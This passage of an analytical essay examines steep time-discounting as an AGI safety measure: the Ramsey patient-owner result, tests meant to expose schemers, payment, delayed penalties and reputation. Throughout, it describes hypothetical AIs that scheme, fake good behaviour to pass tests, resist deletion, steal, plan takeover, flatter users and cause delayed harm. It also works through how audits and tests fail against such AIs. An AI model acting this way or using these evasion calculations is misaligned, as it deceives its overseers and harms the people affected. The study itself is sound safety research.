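Developers could avoid lengthening the half-life by making the AGI faster or rewarding it along the way, but they and their competitors would have to keep choosing these methods even when lengthening it was simpler. Supporters of extreme discounting proposed it mainly for prototypes and tests, and one commenter on *Two Stupid AI Alignment Ideas* expected researchers to remove the discounting later.

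### The most patient owner

Wealth can also shift towards patient agents even if no agent's patience changes. The economist Frank Ramsey conjectured that, in an economy of households with different discount rates, the most patient household would eventually own all the capital and the others would live on their wages. Robert Becker later proved this under certain assumptions, as *Pareto-Optima for a Generalized Ramsey Model* (2019) recounts.

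The result follows because a household saves, and its wealth grows, when the interest rate is higher than its discount rate. As savings build up, the return on capital falls until it matches the discount rate of the most patient household. Every other household then has a discount rate above the interest rate, so it gradually spends its savings.

Suppose two AGIs start with equal wealth, earn 5% a year and have logarithmic utility and no wages. If one discounts at 4% a year and the other at the average human rate of 33%, the more patient one will have about 92% of their combined wealth after ten years and more than 99% after twenty. An AGI whose discounting has a half-life of one day would spend half its wealth every day and have about a thousandth of it left after ten days.

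The standard result assumes that each household's discount rate stays constant and that households can't borrow against future wages or influence market prices. Changing these assumptions can change the outcome. In the model in *Strategic Growth with Recursive Preferences* (2016), discount rates can vary and owners take account of one another's choices, and everyone ends up with some capital. The standard result also assumes that property is secure, so it doesn't cover an AGI that steals what it wants.

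If every AGI were more impatient than people are, Ramsey's result would favour the safety proposal, because capital would tend to end up with patient humans. But a single AGI that was more patient than everyone else could gradually acquire most of the capital. The proposal therefore depends on how patient the most patient AGI is, and one developer could undo the restraint of all the others by giving its AGI a longer discounting half-life.

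## Effects of impatience on testing, bargaining and delayed harm

Impatience could be useful during testing, even if developers meant to remove it later, because a misaligned AGI that can't wait may reveal its goals. *Two Stupid AI Alignment Ideas* uses discounting mainly for this purpose. Testers give a paperclip-making AI a chance to steal resources and make ten extra paperclips, a theft their safety precautions should prevent. If a patient AI leaves the resources alone, the testers can't tell whether the precautions worked or the AI is behaving well only until people trust it and it can take much more. An AI that discounts by 35% an hour places almost no value on what it could take next week, so it steals the resources now and the testers learn what its goals are.

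### Tests that an impatient AI fails

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two tests of this kind: a trap, which fools an AI into showing aims it would rather hide, and an honest test, in which showing its aims really is the AI's best option. A capable AI might recognise a trap. An honest test doesn't depend on fooling the AI, but the AI has to believe the testers, which may be difficult if they have deceived it before.

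Carlsmith compares an AI that wants only reward within the current training episode with a schemer, which behaves well in training to gain power later. Testers can offer the reward-seeker a reward for bad behaviour, and it will accept. They don't know what to offer a schemer, and it may turn down even an attractive offer because it expects to get much more after escaping. Steep discounting would make a schemer less willing to wait for a larger gain, but testers would still have to guess what it wanted.

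The offer also has to be worth more than the AI would lose if caught. If the testers switch it off as soon as it steals, it loses all its future ordinary production. At a discount rate of 35% an hour, an endless stream of that production is worth only about 2.3 hours' output now. Even so, an AI that normally made more than 4.3 paperclips an hour would turn down ten stolen ones, and the testers might mistake this for good values. If the AI expected a day to pass before being switched off, the loss would count about 1/30,000 as much, and it would steal.

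Impatience can lead a misaligned AI to reveal itself in a test only if misbehaving there actually gains it something. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) models a misaligned AI that cares only about what it can do once deployed. If it knows which tasks are simulated, it passes every test, so the tests are worthless. Impatience doesn't help here, because misbehaving in a simulation gains the AI nothing, and even a heavily discounted chance of deployment is reason enough to behave.

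Chen and colleagues propose erasing the AI's memory between tasks so that it can't tell a test from deployment. Suppose there is one test, and people deploy the AI only if it behaves well. Once deployed, a misaligned AI gains 1 by misbehaving and loses 1 by behaving well. A patient AI then does best by behaving well a quarter of the time, so it fails the test three times out of four.

Adding discounting to this model can make the test more revealing. If deployment comes three half-lives after the test and the AI weighs its options afresh at each task, it behaves well only about 6% of the time, since misbehaving might bring an immediate gain while passing a test would bring only a distant one. But an AI that settled on a policy before the first task would still behave well a quarter of the time, because discounting would shrink all its possible gains and losses equally.

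*Testing for Scheming with Model Deletion* proposes a test that removes an AI's reason to wait without changing its patience. Experimenters tell the AI that they will soon delete its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and they must actually be willing to do it. If the AI tries to escape or bargain, that is evidence of scheming; if it accepts deletion, that is evidence against. Steep discounting would weaken the test, because an AGI that cares little about the future might accept deletion whatever its aims were. If it earns a steady reward and discounts with a half-life of one day, deletion in a week matters about as much to it as losing 16 minutes' reward today.

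### Why passing says little about a more patient version

Some bad aims would take months to benefit the AGI, so an impatient AGI would not act on them in a test or anywhere else. If developers later lengthened its discount half-life, those aims could start to affect its behaviour, and the AGI would also gain a reason to fake good behaviour.

Suppose a misaligned AGI can gain 1 unit now by misbehaving in a test, or 1,000 units by waiting a month for deployment. It takes the 1 unit only if its discounting half-life is below about three days. If developers lengthen the half-life from one day to a week, the AGI starts passing the test even though its aims haven't changed. EulersApprentice suggested lengthening the half-life gradually as developers became more confident, but in this case the change would itself cause the behaviour that made them confident.

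Training against what the tests reveal could make this worse. Carlsmith warns that such training may only teach an AI to be more careful about showing its goals. An AGI that discounts the future very steeply would have little use for this caution, but it might keep the habit after developers made it more patient.

An impatient AGI might also reveal itself outside tests. Byrnes worries that a ruthless AGI that feared getting caught would wait until it had a very good plan. One that couldn't wait would act on a worse plan, which people would have a better chance of noticing and stopping. A failed attempt could still do a lot of damage, though.

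Carlsmith sees a related benefit in AIs that want reward only within the current episode. If a takeover is at least six months away and the episode is shorter, such an AI has no reason to help with it. It would report other AIs' plans if that earned it more reward before the episode ended. The benefit shrinks as episodes get longer, and developers who want AIs to do long tasks may well train them on long episodes.

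### Paying an impatient AGI

The LessWrong commenter who wanted AIs to have steep discount rates was concerned with trade rather than testing. The commenter argued that people's wishes change, so they will want to influence an AI after building it, which requires offering something it wants and can get only from them. A metaphorical pat on the head might be enough. In the commenter's view, the AI should discount such rewards steeply so that it doesn't displease people now by starting a long project to get more pats later. It would also spend what it earned instead of investing it, so it would soon need to earn more.

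Impatience can also make an AGI willing to drop a scheme in exchange for a small immediate reward. Suppose a scheme will bring it 1,000 units of reward in 30 days. With a half-life of three days, the scheme is worth about 1 unit now, so an immediate reward of 2 units would persuade the AGI to drop it. With a half-life of one year, the immediate reward would have to be about 945 units. The amount needed rises as the scheme nears completion, so even the AGI with the three-day half-life would want about 100 units with ten days left and 500 with three. For a small reward to work, people would have to discover the scheme early and make sure that the AGI didn't take the reward and carry on anyway.

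Another participant replied that the machine would soon have all the bargaining power. If so, "it is likely to get its way" however steeply it discounts the future. This participant wanted people to program the machine's goals instead of bargaining with it. The first commenter objected that programming a machine and leaving it to run is not control. That objection is fair, but trade wouldn't give people control either if the machine could take what it wanted.

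Byrnes made a similar point in 2026, in reply to a commenter who hoped to pay risk-averse AIs for honest advice. He imagined an AI running 100 copies of itself on servers around the world, with 100 sources of income to support them. It would have no particular reason to care about an offer of $500, and if it could take what it wanted without risk, no offer would be worth anything to it. His argument is weaker while people still control the AGI's hardware and can see what it is doing.

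An analogy that *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* credits to Lukas Finnveden illustrates the limits of payment. A hungry dog responds more strongly to food, but it obeys its trainer only if it thinks obedience is the best way to get food. If the dog is out of sight or finds a spilled stash, hunger makes it less helpful. Impatience can likewise strengthen an AGI's response to payment or make it less helpful. For example, an AGI that values a reward half as much for each day of delay values a payment of 10 units tomorrow at 5 units now, so it would rather steal 6 units today.

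### Harm that arrives next week

An agent that cares little about next week's rewards also cares little about harm that far away. A commenter on *Two Stupid AI Alignment Ideas* pointed out that such an agent would accept a plan that made a few paperclips immediately and destroyed the universe tomorrow. If it normally makes ten paperclips an hour, all its production after tomorrow is worth less than a thousandth of a paperclip to it now, so it would accept the plan for one extra paperclip today.

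An AGI that discounts steeply could do great harm without seeking power. It would only need a job in which quick results have delayed side effects, such as running a chemical plant or approving software updates. Steep discounting makes an AGI more likely to harm people through neglect, even though it makes a patient plan against them less likely.

An AGI that cared about people could still cause delayed harm if it discounted their future welfare. Suppose its concern for their welfare halved with each day of delay, and it was considering a medicine that would relieve a headache now but injure a million people in a month. It would give those million injuries, taken together, about a thousandth of the weight of one injury today.

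Designers could try to make the AGI discount its own rewards steeply but discount human welfare at the rate people do. Both participants in the LessWrong exchange favoured something like that rate for human welfare. One reasoned that an AI that cared only about people's present welfare could threaten them with a horrible future. The other thought that an AI that wanted for people what they want for themselves would weigh their future as they do, whether or not it discounted anything else.

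An AGI of this kind would reject the medicine, but it would also have preferences about people's lives years from now, which would give it a reason to seek long-range influence. Byrnes fears that a superintelligence motivated only by human pleasure might strap everyone to tables and keep them drugged. Making it impatient about its own rewards would not remove that motive.

### Punishment and reputation

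Delayed punishment has the same weakness. Suppose an agent can gain 1 unit by breaking a rule, and its operators are certain to catch and penalize it. The table shows how large the penalty must be to cancel the gain.

| Delay before the penalty | Average person, exponential | Exponential, half-life of one day | Hyperbolic, first half-life of one day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.04 |
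| 1 day | 1.00 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 week | 1.01 | 128 | 8 |
| 30 days | 1.02 | 1.1 billion | 31 |

If the operators have only a 10% chance of catching the agent, every figure becomes ten times as large. The hyperbolic curve helps here because it falls slowly at long delays, so a penalty a month away still has some effect.

Operators can't keep raising the penalty, because an AGI can't lose more than it has or expects to get. A threat of shutdown next week would hardly matter to the exponential AGI with a half-life of one day, so a weekly audit would do little to deter it, however severe the consequences. Monitoring that detected a violation and responded within an hour would work much better, but an AGI that needs such close supervision is less useful.

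Reputation works through delayed rewards too. Suppose customers' trust brings an AGI 1 unit a day from tomorrow onwards, and one dishonest deal today would end that trust for good. With γ = 0.99 per day, trust is worth 99 units to the AGI. With γ = 0.5, it is worth only 1, so the AGI would cheat for any immediate gain above 1 unit. Rewarding good conduct sooner would help, for instance by having customers check each deal within the hour and pay a bonus for honesty.

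The human studies mentioned earlier link steep discounting with addiction, which is consistent with this, but they don't establish that impatience causes addiction. Drug use could make people more impatient, or something else, such as stress or poverty, could contribute to both. A stronger test would be to change how steeply people discount and see whether their drug use changes. Even a causal effect in people would give only a rough idea of how an AGI hundreds of times more impatient than any person would behave.

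### Approval now or approval in the end

If an AGI wants approval, its time horizon affects how it tries to get it. Byrnes argues this in his 2026 discussion of human-like social drives, where he imagines asking an AGI for a plan to make superintelligence safe. If the AGI's overriding goal is for people to be pleased with its answer soon, he expects it to try to please and convince them rather than to be scrupulously correct. If its goal is for them to be pleased in the long run, he thinks the result would be worse, because the AGI would try to take over the world and brainwash them.

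An impatient AGI would be more likely to flatter people, which is probably better than a takeover but would make it a poor adviser. Byrnes notes that people can be convinced by plans that don't work. His evidence is that AI safety experts disagree all the time, so some of them must be wrong.

Suppose an AGI notices a flaw in a plan its user likes. If it praises the plan, it gets 1 unit of approval today and loses 10 in a month, when the plan fails. If it points out the flaw, it loses 1 unit today and gains 10 in a month, when the user sees that the AGI was right. Compared with praise, honesty gets it 2 units less today and 20 more in a month. The AGI will be honest only if its discounting half-life is longer than about nine days. With a half-life of one day, it will praise the plan even if it knows exactly how the plan will fail.

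Byrnes suspects that an AGI would learn to seem honest more easily than it would learn to be honest, because seeming honest immediately affects how the other person reacts. The consequences of bad advice may take months to appear, so an impatient AGI might have even less reason to learn to be honest.

In a dialogue Byrnes wrote, an optimist replies that a flattering AGI can still be useful if people give it tasks they can check. A pessimist doubts that any such task would do enough to protect the world from other dangerous AIs. The optimist has a stronger case for ordinary work. If a user can run a program and see at once whether it works, the AGI has to write a working program to please the user, but it can win approval for a program with a fault that takes a year to appear.

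An AGI that took pride in honesty, as Byrnes hopes one might, could be both impatient and truthful. It would feel that pride as it told the user about the flaw in the plan, without having to wait a month for the plan to fail.
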